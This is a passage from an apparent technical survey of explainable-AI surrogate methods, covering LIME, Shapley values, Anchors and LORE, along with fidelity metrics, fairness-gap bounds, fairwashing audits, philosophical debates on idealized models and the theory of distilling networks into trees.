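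A very narrow LIME kernel would give a different answer, because almost all the weight would go to the applicant and the three variants with one input hidden. Hiding income lowers the log-odds from 1 to −1, so income gets a coefficient of 2. Debt also gets 2, and the missed payment gets 1. Income therefore looks twice as important as the missed payment, although their Shapley values are equal. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) also reports that LIME's usual kernel and the Shapley kernel can divide nonlinear effects quite differently.

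The argument for Shapley values is that they are the only additive attributions that add up to the output, give nothing to an absent input, and never lower an input's attribution when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. But these properties don't determine how to hide an input. Kernel SHAP commonly replaces hidden inputs with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that whether the result is correct depends on this choice. The number of combinations in the full calculation also doubles with each added input, from eight for three inputs to over a million for twenty, so in practice the software samples them.

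### Rules instead of weights

A list of coefficients doesn't show how far from the original case it still holds. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore replaced the linear formula with an if-then rule. A rule is an *anchor* if at least 95% of the invented cases that satisfy it get the same output as the original. For one model of loan repayment, a credit score of 649 or less was enough to anchor a prediction of a bad loan. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds conditions one at a time, using its queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Of the anchors it finds, it returns the one that covers the most cases.

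Researchers asked 26 students to predict a model's output on new cases, but only when they felt very confident. For a model that predicts income, students who had seen one anchor made predictions for 43% of cases, and all were correct. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89% of cases, and 68% of those predictions were correct. For one image in a question-answering task, LIME users were right 57.5% of the time, down from 61.5% with no explanation, while anchor users were right 93% of the time. On rearrest data, the two methods performed equally well after one explanation.

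Anchors are least useful for borderline decisions. When the income model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over 50,000 dollars, his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, race, occupation and marital status, so the rule applied to hardly anyone else.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) presents LORE, a method that also shows what would change the outcome. LORE starts with copies of the case, then repeatedly mixes and alters their inputs, keeping the variants that stay close to the original. It does this once for variants with the same decision and once for variants with the opposite decision, so that both sides of the boundary are well represented. It then fits a small decision tree to these variants. The branch that contains the case gives the reason for the decision, and the nearest branches with the opposite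 outcome give *counterfactual rules*. In one illustration, the reason for refusing a 22-year-old a loan is that he is 25 or under, has no job and wants more than 5,000. He would get a loan if he were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if he worked as a clerk and owned a car.

The counterfactual rules were much less reliable than the trees they came from. Across three data sets and three kinds of black box, LORE's trees had an average F1 score of 0.993 on the invented cases used to fit them. But when Guidotti and colleagues made the changes the rules called for and queried the black box again, it returned the predicted decision only 59% of the time. The other methods they tried for generating neighbours did worse. A lender that sends out such advice should therefore first run the changed application through its own model.

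### Unstable explanations and impossible applicants

All these methods use random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and measured how much the inputs in the rules overlapped across runs, where 1 means every run used the same inputs. For one type of model trained on German credit records, the average overlap was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors.

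Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, tested LIME's fitting procedure on 250 people from American census data, with a random forest as the target. He first built each neighbourhood from the 150 most similar real records. Drawing a new sample from those records changed which input had the largest coefficient for 8% of people. Shuffling values between the records, which breaks up realistic combinations, changed it for 20%. Yet all these surrogates matched the forest about equally well on other real people nearby, so comparing their fidelity would not have shown that they ranked different inputs first.

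LIME's own sampler ranked a different input first for 90% of people, and its surrogates matched the forest less closely. But it differs from the other samplers in several ways, including how widely it searches, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Burger also checked whether the invented people could exist. When he added bell-curve noise to five numerical inputs, 73% of the results had impossible values, mostly a negative capital gain or capital loss. Most of these cases involve people with no gains or losses. Noise is as likely to push each of those two figures below zero as above it, so at least one becomes negative three times out of four. Preserving the correlations between inputs didn't help. LIME's own sampler, tested on a different set of six inputs, produced impossible values only 0.2% of the time, but a detector flagged 36% of its invented people as unusual, compared with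 10% of real people. A target model's outputs for such invented people may have little to do with how it treats real applicants.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same decision, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all accepted that the sizes of the attributions weren't comparable between methods, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, how those inputs ranked and whether each counted for or against the outcome.

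The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting pairs of explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the methods measure different things. In the loan example, LIME with a narrow kernel measures what happens if one input changes and the rest stay fixed, while Shapley values average an input's effect over every combination of the other inputs. An analyst who knows which of these the applicant is asking about has a reason to choose one method over the other.

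Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP cannot answer some questions. Their theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference population. It is linear if, in an additive model without pair terms, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own curve.

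A complete attribution method can give an input an attribution of zero even where the output is changing, as the function f(x) = x² shows. Because the function has only one input, the method must give it an attribution of f(x) minus the average of f. If f averages 1 over the reference inputs, the attribution is 1 − 1 = 0 at both x = 1 and x = −1, although the output is rising steeply at x = 1 and falling at x = −1. An auditor who read the zero as "this input has no effect" would be wrong at both points, and could not tell from the attribution whether the output was rising or falling.

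Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, for model families as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading such attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a change in one input. This worst-case result doesn't apply to simple families such as linear models, but the researchers also found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend deciding on the exact question before querying the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, if an applicant asks whether paying off some debt would help, the lender can submit the same application with several lower debts and compare the outputs.

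### Bending the line and scoring it locally

Several recent methods keep LIME's plan but replace its straight line. HF-LIME, by Shrestha and colleagues, uses *hinge functions*, which stay at zero up to a threshold and then rise or fall in a straight line. Two hinges meeting at zero make a V that passes through the outputs of x² at −1, 0 and 1, where the straight line was flat. HF-LIME also samples from a ball around the case, instead of sampling widely and giving distant samples less weight.

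HF-LIME was tested on five data sets (wine, diabetes, breast cancer, credit and liver disease) with three kinds of target model and six kernel widths. Its typical error in matching the target was 65% lower than LIME's on average. Much of that gain comes from better sampling, because LEMON, an earlier method that changes the sampling but still fits a straight line, had already cut LIME's error by 47%. HF-LIME's error was 32% lower than LEMON's, although LEMON had the lower error in a few settings, including a neural network for breast cancer at LIME's default width. The test points were also invented, and they came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which favours those two over LIME.

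In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit an ordinary decision tree to the neighbourhood and then soften its tests, so that an applicant just above a debt threshold gets nearly the same output as one just below it. This also lets a program adjust all the tests together instead of choosing them one by one. With a neural network as the target, these trees matched it better than a linear surrogate did on seven of eight tabular data sets. The table shows results for four of the eight. Fidelity is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate no better than a constant. Stability is the similarity of attributions between runs, with a maximum of 1.

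| Data set | Fidelity, linear | Fidelity, neural tree | Stability, linear | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

The neural trees were less stable than the linear surrogates on all eight data sets, though often only slightly. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation between runs could help analysts find a more faithful explanation. That may be true for a researcher who runs the method many times, but an applicant who receives a single explanation has no other runs to compare it with, and another run might have explained the decision differently.

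Burger's proposal leaves the surrogate alone and changes how analysts score it. He proposes that they state which distribution of inputs they care about, measure the average squared difference D between surrogate and target on fresh inputs from it, and compare this with a simple reference such as a constant prediction:

```
Target-Model Skill = 1 − D(surrogate) / D(reference)
```

A skill of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference. Burger tried this on an artificial problem in which a neural network separates two interlocking crescents of points. He picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided and fitted a local surrogate around each. Average skill was 0.74 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the point the surrogate was supposed to explain. The poor fit there had little effect on the overall score because just 4% of the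 test inputs fell in that inner region.

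## How closely a surrogate matches, and what a close match can hide

A surrogate short enough to read will usually give different outputs from the black-box model on some inputs. Analysts summarize these differences in a single number, and their choice of metric can change which of two surrogates looks like the better copy.

### Four measures that can disagree

The *agreement rate*, which was 90% for the lender's ten past borrowers, is the share of matching verdicts. The other common measures compare the two models' numerical outputs, often their log-odds. If f is the target's output for a case and g is the surrogate's, they are

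```
mean absolute difference = average of |f − g|
root mean squared error  = √( average of (f − g)² )
R²                       = 1 − [ average of (f − g)² ] / [ variance of f ]
```

Suppose the lender's network predicts default whenever the log-odds are above zero. An analyst builds two copies of it, a small tree and a linear score, and tries both on five applicants.

| Applicant | Target's log-odds | Tree | Linear score |
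|---|---|---|---|
| K | −4.0 | −2.0 | −3.4 |
| L | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| M | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| N | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| O | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The tree is exactly right for four applicants and off by 2 for K. The linear score is off by 0.6 for everyone.

| Measure | Tree | Linear score | Closer copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 100% | 80% | tree |
| Mean absolute difference in log-odds | 0.40 | 0.60 | tree |
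| Root mean squared error in log-odds | 0.89 | 0.60 | linear score |
| R² in log-odds | 0.86 | 0.94 | linear score |
| Root mean squared error in probability | 0.05 | 0.09 | tree |

Squaring gives one large miss more weight than several small ones, so the linear score does better on both measures that use squared errors in log-odds. On the same cases and the same scale, R² and root mean squared error always rank surrogates the same way, because R² only divides the squared error by a fixed number. The linear score does worse on agreement because M is close to the cut-off, where a small miss is enough to change the verdict. Converting the outputs to probabilities reverses the ranking by squared error, because the tree's miss on K is then only the difference between a 2% and a 12% risk.

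The right measure depends on what the lender does with the output. If the lender only approves or refuses loans, the tree is the better copy. If it sets interest rates by risk, the tree's error on K matters, because the tree puts K's odds of default seven times higher than the network does.

A useless surrogate can also have a high agreement rate. If the network approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with it on 95% of them. Its R² would be zero at best, since its output never varies.

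The choice of measure matters less when one kind of surrogate is closer for nearly every model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared two kinds of surrogate for 32 models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. A language model wrote one kind, with a median of 128 terms, and the other was an analyst's additive formula with 42. The language model's surrogates were closer for 28 of the 32 models by R² and for 29 by mean absolute difference, so the two measures disagreed on at least one model. The size of the improvement also looks different on each measure. Mean R² was only slightly higher, at 0.976 instead of 0.959, but the mean absolute difference in log-odds was a third lower, at 0.126 instead of 0.186. For a patient with a 50% risk, that is an error of about three percentage points instead of nearly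 five.

### The same surrogate on different people

Every one of these figures describes a surrogate together with a set of inputs. If the inputs fall into several groups, overall disagreement is a weighted average:

```
d = share(1) × d(1) + share(2) × d(2) + ...
```

Here d(1) is the share of the first group on which the surrogate and the target disagree. Burger gives the same formula for squared error. The weights come from the population, so a change in the population can lower fidelity even if neither model changes.

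Suppose the earlier tree that tests only missed payments and debt disagrees with the network on half of high earners with heavy debts and on 2% of other applicants. If those high earners make up 5% of applicants, overall disagreement is 4.4% and the tree's fidelity is 95.6%. If the lender then opens branches in a wealthy city and the share of high earners with heavy debts rises to 30%, disagreement rises to 16.4% and fidelity drops to 83.6%.

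R² can change even when the misses stay the same size. The linear score in the table is off by 0.6 for each of the five applicants, but its R² is 0.94 because they differ widely in risk. Among borderline applicants, whose log-odds might have a variance of only 0.6, the same misses would give an R² of 0.4.

*KAISEN* (2026), which examines audits of clinical risk models, warns that differences in a model's errors between patient groups can widen after deployment as patients and coding practices change. An auditor should therefore record when each fidelity figure was measured and measure it again when the population changes.

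### What a 95% match implies about two groups

Suppose a lender's critics want to know whether its network approves members of group A more often than members of group B. They have only a surrogate and its fidelity. Write d(A) and d(B) for the share of each group on which the surrogate and the network disagree. Within group A, the two models' approval rates can differ only because of people on whom the models disagree, so the rates are at most d(A) apart. The same holds for group B. If "gap" means A's approval rate minus B's, it follows that

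```
|target's gap − surrogate's gap| ≤ d(A) + d(B)
```

With 5% disagreement in each group, the surrogate's gap can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. The worst case occurs when the surrogate errs in opposite directions for the two groups:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Surrogate | 55% | 55% | none |

This surrogate matches the network on 95% of the people in each group but shows no gap in approval rates between the groups. If it had wrongly approved as many people as it wrongly refused within each group, it would have shown the network's gap correctly, with the same 95% fidelity.

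The bound is much weaker when the critics know only the overall fidelity, because the disagreements may all fall on the smaller group. If overall disagreement is 5% and the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants, the surrogate could misdescribe half of that group. For two groups that together make up all applicants, the largest possible error in the gap at 95% fidelity is:

| Smaller group's share of applicants | Largest error in the gap |
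|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points |
| 25% | 20 points |
| 10% | 50 points |
| 5% | 100 points |

Some definitions of fairness make the relevant groups smaller still. *Equal opportunity* compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, here those who would repay. If the smaller group makes up 10% of applicants and 60% of its members would repay, those members are only 6% of all applicants. A surrogate with 95% fidelity could disagree with the black box about five out of six of them.

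A high R² can hide errors about a group in the same way. Suppose the network subtracts 1 from the log-odds of everyone in a group that makes up 10% of applicants, and the surrogate leaves out this subtraction but otherwise matches the network exactly. Its mean squared error is 0.1. If the network's log-odds have a variance of 2, the surrogate's R² is 0.95, even though it predicts a 50% risk for group members whose risk is 27% according to the network.

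These are worst cases, but ordinary fitting tends towards them, because the way to reduce total error most is to fit the largest group well. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a single model can fit a mixed population badly. The model can follow the majority and misrepresent a minority, or it can describe an average that fits nobody. If a network's predicted risk rises with age for applicants in one group and falls equally with age in another group of the same size, the best straight line through both is flat, and a reader would conclude that age has no effect.

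*Beyond the Mean* (2026) measured this kind of uneven match in a language model trained to answer surveys as people would. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one measure of its agreement with real respondents was 0.85 overall, 0.69 for the oldest group and 0.40 for conservatives. Some groups were small, so these differences are only suggestive. The simulator copied people rather than another model, but in either case an overall average can hide poor matches within groups.

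### Equal fidelity from different inputs

A surrogate can have high fidelity and still be wrong about which inputs the target uses. Suppose the network's log-odds depend only on income, in a straight line, but the analyst's data contain only the average house price in each applicant's neighbourhood. If income and house prices have a correlation of ρ, the best linear surrogate has

```
R² = ρ²
```

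With a correlation of 0.98, the surrogate's R² is 0.96, about the average for the analyst's formulas in Liu and Yang's experiment, even though the network doesn't use house prices. Correlations in real data can be even stronger. In a standard data set on breast tumours that Burger used, the mean radius and mean perimeter of cell nuclei have a correlation of about 0.998. If a linear model used one of these measurements and its surrogate used the other, the surrogate's R² would be above 0.99.

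Statisticians encounter the same problem in ordinary model fitting. *Can we Agree?* (2023) traces the term *Rashomon effect* in this field to the statistician Leo Breiman, who used it in 2001 to describe how models that fit the same data almost equally well can rely on different inputs. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose error is close to the lowest achievable, and surrogates have Rashomon sets too.

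Surrogates in such a set can also contradict each other about individuals. If two surrogates each disagree with the target on 10% of applicants, and these are different applicants, the surrogates give opposite verdicts on 20%. For an applicant the target refused, one surrogate could predict refusal and the other approval, even though both have 90% fidelity.

Rudin gives an example with higher stakes. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, a fairly accurate surrogate could contain a rule that predicts arrest for people because they are black. The rule would reproduce many of the model's outputs but misdescribe how it calculates them. Conversely, if a model does use race, a surrogate can match it using correlated inputs instead. Similarly, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that two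 language models that agree on predictions do not necessarily agree on attributions.

Many surrogates fit a model about equally well, so a company under audit that chooses the surrogate itself can present one that looks fairer than the model. This practice is known as *fairwashing*.

### Checks for an auditor

To measure fidelity, the auditor, not the company, should draw a random sample of the people the model is used on. The analyst should not have fitted the surrogate to any of these cases. If the auditor can see each person's group and the target's verdict on them, the auditor can calculate the approval gap directly from those verdicts and use the surrogate only to look for possible causes.

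Testing a surrogate on fresh cases cannot replace that direct calculation. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that surrogates that understated a model's unfairness usually kept their high fidelity on people outside the sample used to fit them. They conclude that fidelity alone is a misleading guide to the quality of an explanation.

Reporting fidelity separately for each group tightens the bound on the gap, because the auditor can then use the actual d(A) and d(B), but the groups must be large enough. If a surrogate matches the target on all 30 sampled members of a group, the true disagreement in that group could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. To rule out disagreement above 5%, the auditor needs 59 members without a single mismatch. *KAISEN* points out that the same clean audit result can mean that there is no disparity,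 that the test used the wrong inputs, or that the group was too small for the test to detect anything.

A further check is to report the range of unfairness among all surrogates of similar fidelity. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, show how to compute such a range exactly for some transparent models. They do this for models of real outcomes, but an auditor can put the target's outputs in place of the outcomes. The problem then becomes:

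```
find the smallest and the largest value of   gap(g)
among all surrogates g with                  size(g) ≤ α
and                                          disagreement(g) ≤ lowest possible disagreement + ε
```

A general-purpose solver can find both extremes without listing every surrogate. Langlade and colleagues did this for point scores and decision diagrams (a relative of decision trees). They found that models within one percentage point of the best training accuracy ranged from strongly favouring a protected group to clearly disadvantaging it. Requiring shorter models narrowed the range but sometimes disadvantaged particular groups, so the surrogates that remain aren't necessarily the fairest or most faithful.

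Aïvodji and colleagues calculated a similar range for logistic regressions that copied neural networks, at fidelities from 70% to 98%. The range was wider for a network that predicts income from census data than for one that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS records. A fair-looking surrogate is poor evidence that the target is fair if the range includes surrogates much fairer than the target. But if every surrogate in the range has nearly the same gap as the target, nobody can choose a flattering one at that fidelity.

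An auditor with query access can also shrink the range. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this for a classifier of hateful comments that they had deliberately made worse at judging comments about some groups. Their surrogates were small language models, not transparent models. In each round, the method looks for two surrogates that match the classifier's scores on every comment queried so far, one with the largest possible gap between groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the classifier on the comments where these two disagree most.

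The midpoint between the extremes came within 0.02 of the true gap after 144 queries on average, compared with 5,956 when the researchers queried a random sample balanced across groups. A surrogate needed around 500 queries to reliably mimic the classifier's scores, so the auditor can estimate the gap before having a good copy. But the researchers could tell when the estimate was accurate only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would see only the distance between the two extremes, which in one set of tuning runs was still about 0.17 when the average error had fallen to about 0.02.

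### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that any explanation separate from the model "must be wrong" somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, people would not need the model. If it matches on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%. Someone who doesn't know which cases those are cannot trust the explanation of any particular case. Rudin concludes that they therefore cannot trust the black box either.

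The argument is strongest when the target is too complex to read. If the target is simple but secret, such as a lender's three-line score, an outsider might recover it exactly, and the copy would then be a perfect explanation even though the lender still used the original. The claim that a copy that is wrong 10% of the time can't be trusted at all also depends on whether anyone can find the errors. An auditor with query access can run both models on an applicant and see whether the outputs match. But a match doesn't show that both models reached the output in the same way, and Rudin regards this as the more important problem.

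Philosophers of science have replied that useful models are often false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that a surrogate performs a different calculation from its target and matches it imperfectly. He argues that these faults don't prevent it from giving significant understanding, because many successful scientific models share them. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules never interacted. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for their interactions, is more accurate. But the simpler law is roughly right over a wide range of conditions, and physicists know where it fails. Leaving out the interactions also shows that they make little difference within that range.

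Fleisher's other example distorts its subject even more. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food by modelling the sharing as a repeated game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the model isolates the long-run benefit of returning favours. Fleisher thinks LIME similarly sets the influence of most inputs to zero so that a reader can see which ones matter in cases close to the one being explained. He admits that current methods often contradict each other, and claims only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle.

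Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, but wants researchers to test whether a distortion is harmless for the purpose at hand. In 2021 a Dutch institute simplified its calculations by modelling nitrogen pollution as spreading only five kilometres from roads but much further from farms. The institute later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. The error might not have mattered for estimating total pollution, but it was serious when the question was who had caused it. Similarly, a surrogate with high overall fidelity can misdescribe one group of borrowers, and that error may be harmless for one purpose but serious for another.

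Sullivan distinguishes two tests for a surrogate. The first is whether it gives the same outputs as the target, which is what fidelity measures. The second is whether the target's decision stays the same without the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The house-price surrogate does well on the first test, with an R² of 0.96. It fails the second because the network's output changes when the auditor changes an applicant's income, which the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fall short of the standard that the gas law meets.

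Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares short trees and rule lists to the *toy models* of science, which are extremely simple and heavily distorted. But he notes that the ideal gas law, a toy model, describes gases, as do its more accurate rivals, while a surrogate describes another model. Many different surrogates can fit the target model equally well, so Páez thinks no one can claim that any of them has isolated the factors that make the difference. He values them instead as tools that help people use the target and work out what would change its output. To count as such a tool, a surrogate must approximate the target reasonably well, and researchers must test whether its intended users understand it.

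Páez goes too far when he attributes the variety of surrogates to the lack of a known ground truth. The target performs one definite calculation, and anyone who can query it can check whether income affects the output. His demand for user tests is more convincing, since researchers often skip them. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

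The comparison with physics is weakest for those users. Physicists know when not to rely on the gas law, but as Sullivan notes, many people who receive explanations of AI decisions know little about how these systems work and cannot tell where the distortions are. Rudin suggests calling what surrogates provide "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. It may be true, as a summary, that a network refuses most people from neighbourhoods with cheap houses, but false that it refused a particular applicant because of her neighbourhood.

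## When a simple model can match a complex one

A lender that uses a neural network might want a simple model for two reasons. It may want to know what the network does, which requires *reproduction*, meaning that the simple model gives the same output as the network for each applicant, mistakes included. Or it may want to stop using the network, which requires only *replacement*, meaning that the simple model predicts repayment equally well. A simple model can succeed at either one and fail at the other, though people often treat success at one as evidence of success at both.

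### Equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose the network and a short tree each predict correctly for 800 of 1,000 past borrowers. There are only two possible verdicts, so when both models are wrong about a borrower, they agree with each other. They disagree only where one is right and the other wrong:

```
disagreements = network's mistakes + tree's mistakes − 2 × shared mistakes
```

| Mistakes the two models share | Borrowers they disagree on | Tree's fidelity to the network |
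|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 80% |
| 40 (expected if mistakes are independent) | 320 | 68% |
| 0 | 400 | 60% |

If a black-box model and its copy are each right 80% of the time, the copy's fidelity can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. The range narrows as accuracy rises. Two models that are each right 98% of the time can disagree on at most 4% of cases.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models that estimate which of 442,067 respondents to an American health survey had ever had a heart attack. It measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who had a heart attack than to a random person who hadn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. An explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430, compared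 with 0.8439 for CatBoost, which adds up many small trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL. TabICL is a *tabular foundation model*, a neural network already trained on a huge number of other tables that predicts new cases by reading labelled examples, without further training.

Despite this near-tie, the additive model's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 to 0.991 with those of the tree-based models, but only 0.83 with those of the foundation models. After the best linear rescaling, the additive model would match a tree-based model with an R² of at least 0.97 and a foundation model with one of about 0.69. Part of the difference may come from scale, because the researchers gave heart attacks extra weight when training the additive model but used the foundation models as published. An additive model fitted to TabICL's outputs might also come closer. Even so, nobody could have told from the accuracy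 figures which black boxes the additive model resembled.

### What trees and additive models cannot copy

Some targets don't suit a given kind of transparent model, however many cases the analyst collects. The standard example for trees is *parity*. The target has n yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are "yes". A small network can compute this with n internal units. The first unit switches on if at least one input is "yes", the second if at least two are, and so on, and the network's output is

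```
unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 − unit 4 + ...
```

With three "yes" inputs, three units are on and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. For 20 inputs, the network consists of 440 numbers.

A decision tree needs 2ⁿ leaves to compute the parity of n binary inputs. If the path to some leaf tested fewer than n inputs, flipping an untested input would change the parity but not the leaf or its output, so the tree would be wrong about one of the two cases. A perfect tree must therefore test all n inputs on every path. Each leaf then receives exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible cases, so a tree for n = 20 has 1,048,576 leaves.

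Allowing the copy to be approximate doesn't help. If all cases are equally common and the path to a leaf skips even one input, that leaf gives the right answer for exactly half the cases that reach it. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore agrees with 20-input parity in at most 50.05% of cases, barely better than a coin toss.

This is a limit of trees rather than of human understanding, since anyone can follow the instruction "count the yeses and check whether the total is odd". Vidal and Ferry note that decision diagrams, where branches can merge again, express such patterns compactly. A diagram for 20 inputs needs only 39 tests, one for the first input and two for each later input (one for when the count so far is odd and one for when it is even). Lenders have no reason to use parity, but a tree also grows quickly when the effect of each input depends on many others.

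For additive models, an analyst can calculate the limit exactly if the inputs are independent. Split the target into its average, a curve for each input, and a remainder. The curve for income shows how far the target's average output at each income lies above or below its overall average. Because the curves have absorbed these averages, the remainder averages zero at every value of every single input. It is therefore uncorrelated with any curve that depends on one input, and no choice of curves can reduce the error it causes. The best additive surrogate is the average plus the curves, and it has

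```
R² = variance due to single inputs / total variance
```

Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two single terms each have a variance of 1, and the product term has a variance of 4, so the best additive surrogate has an R² of 2/6, or one third. Adding the product term raises R² to 1. For the network described earlier, which penalises only the combination of low income and high debt, the same calculation gives the best additive surrogate an R² of two thirds.

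Pair terms aren't enough when a target depends on interactions among more than two inputs. Parity with 20 inputs is a product of 20 factors, and an additive model with all 190 pair terms still has an R² of zero. If the inputs are correlated, the variance doesn't divide cleanly between individual inputs and their interactions, and an additive surrogate can do better because one input partly predicts another.

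### Getting a tree out of a network

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, studied the more hopeful case of a network that has in effect learned a small tree. The analyst has the target model f, including its weights, and a sample of inputs from some distribution D, and wants to find a readable model that rarely disagrees with f on inputs from D. The theory doesn't use real-world outcomes, so it covers only how well the readable model reproduces f. Boix-Adserà warns against expecting to distil an arbitrary network into something usefully simpler. Success must depend on some structure in the trained weights.

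The structure he relies on is the *linear representation property*. As a network processes a case, each of its internal units produces a number. The property holds for a yes-or-no fact about the case if some weighted sum of these numbers equals 1 when the fact is true and 0 when it is false, and the weights are not too large. For a tree, the relevant facts are the combinations of conditions along its paths, such as "two or more missed payments and debt above 40%". If the network encodes all of these, the analyst can recover the tree as follows:

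1. For each single condition, try to predict it from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Keep the conditions for which this works.
2. Add one more condition to each of those kept, test the combinations in the same way, and repeat down to the depth of the tree.
3. Estimate how the network classifies the cases that satisfy each surviving combination.
4. Assemble the survivors into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

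Without the test on the internal numbers, the search would be impractical, because 100 yes-or-no inputs allow about 2.5 billion combinations of up to five conditions. Boix-Adserà proved that a network can encode only a limited number of combinations with small weights, so the number that pass the test stays manageable. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other distributions, the bound on running time also grows exponentially with the tree's depth. An analyst who can only query the network faces a problem that is NP-hard in general, so access to the weights helps here even though nobody can read them.

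He tested the method on networks that he had trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs. For trees five levels deep, the widest search recovered four of the five trees almost perfectly and matched the fifth on 97% of inputs, after testing about 0.02% of the possible combinations. The narrowest search matched only 69% to 81% of inputs. These networks had learned trees because they were trained to imitate them, but a network trained on loan records may not have learned a small tree that the search could find.

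Query access is enough when only a few of the target model's inputs affect its output, because an auditor can find those inputs and tabulate their effects. The number of queries needed grows with the logarithm of the total number of inputs, but roughly doubles with each additional relevant input.

The theory also covers how many sample inputs the analyst needs. If the readable family contains arbitrarily close copies of every target under consideration, the number grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε, where ε is again the tolerated error and δ is the chance of failure. Unlike the bound of Ozaki and colleagues, this number doesn't depend on the size of the family, because the analyst already has the target and needs the sample only to learn which inputs are common. But when only imperfect copies exist and the analyst wants the best of them, no finite sample is enough for some families.

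### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Replacing a model differs from copying it because real outcomes are partly unpredictable. Two applicants with the same income, debt and missed payments may behave differently, for instance because one later falls ill. Researchers call this unpredictable part *noise*. A fixed model has none, since it normally gives the same output for the same input. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives this as the reason that approximating an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while predicting real, noisy outcomes does not.

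The argument depends on the Rashomon set, which contains every model in a family whose error exceeds the best model's by at most a margin θ. If θ is 0.01, that margin is one percentage point. The *Rashomon ratio* is the share of the family that belongs to the set.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model. The best model's curve for age might have dozens of small wiggles. If the set is large, other curves close to this one are nearly as accurate. A readable curve with five flat steps may be close enough to be one of them. The argument holds only if the set extends far enough around the complicated model to include a simple one.

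Noise in the outcomes makes it easier for a simple model to match a complex one, because it narrows the gap in their error rates. Suppose model A misclassifies 5% of borrowers and model B 10%, and then chance events reverse one outcome in five. The error rates become about 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The gap is also harder to measure, because with 1,000 test cases the standard error of A's error rate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

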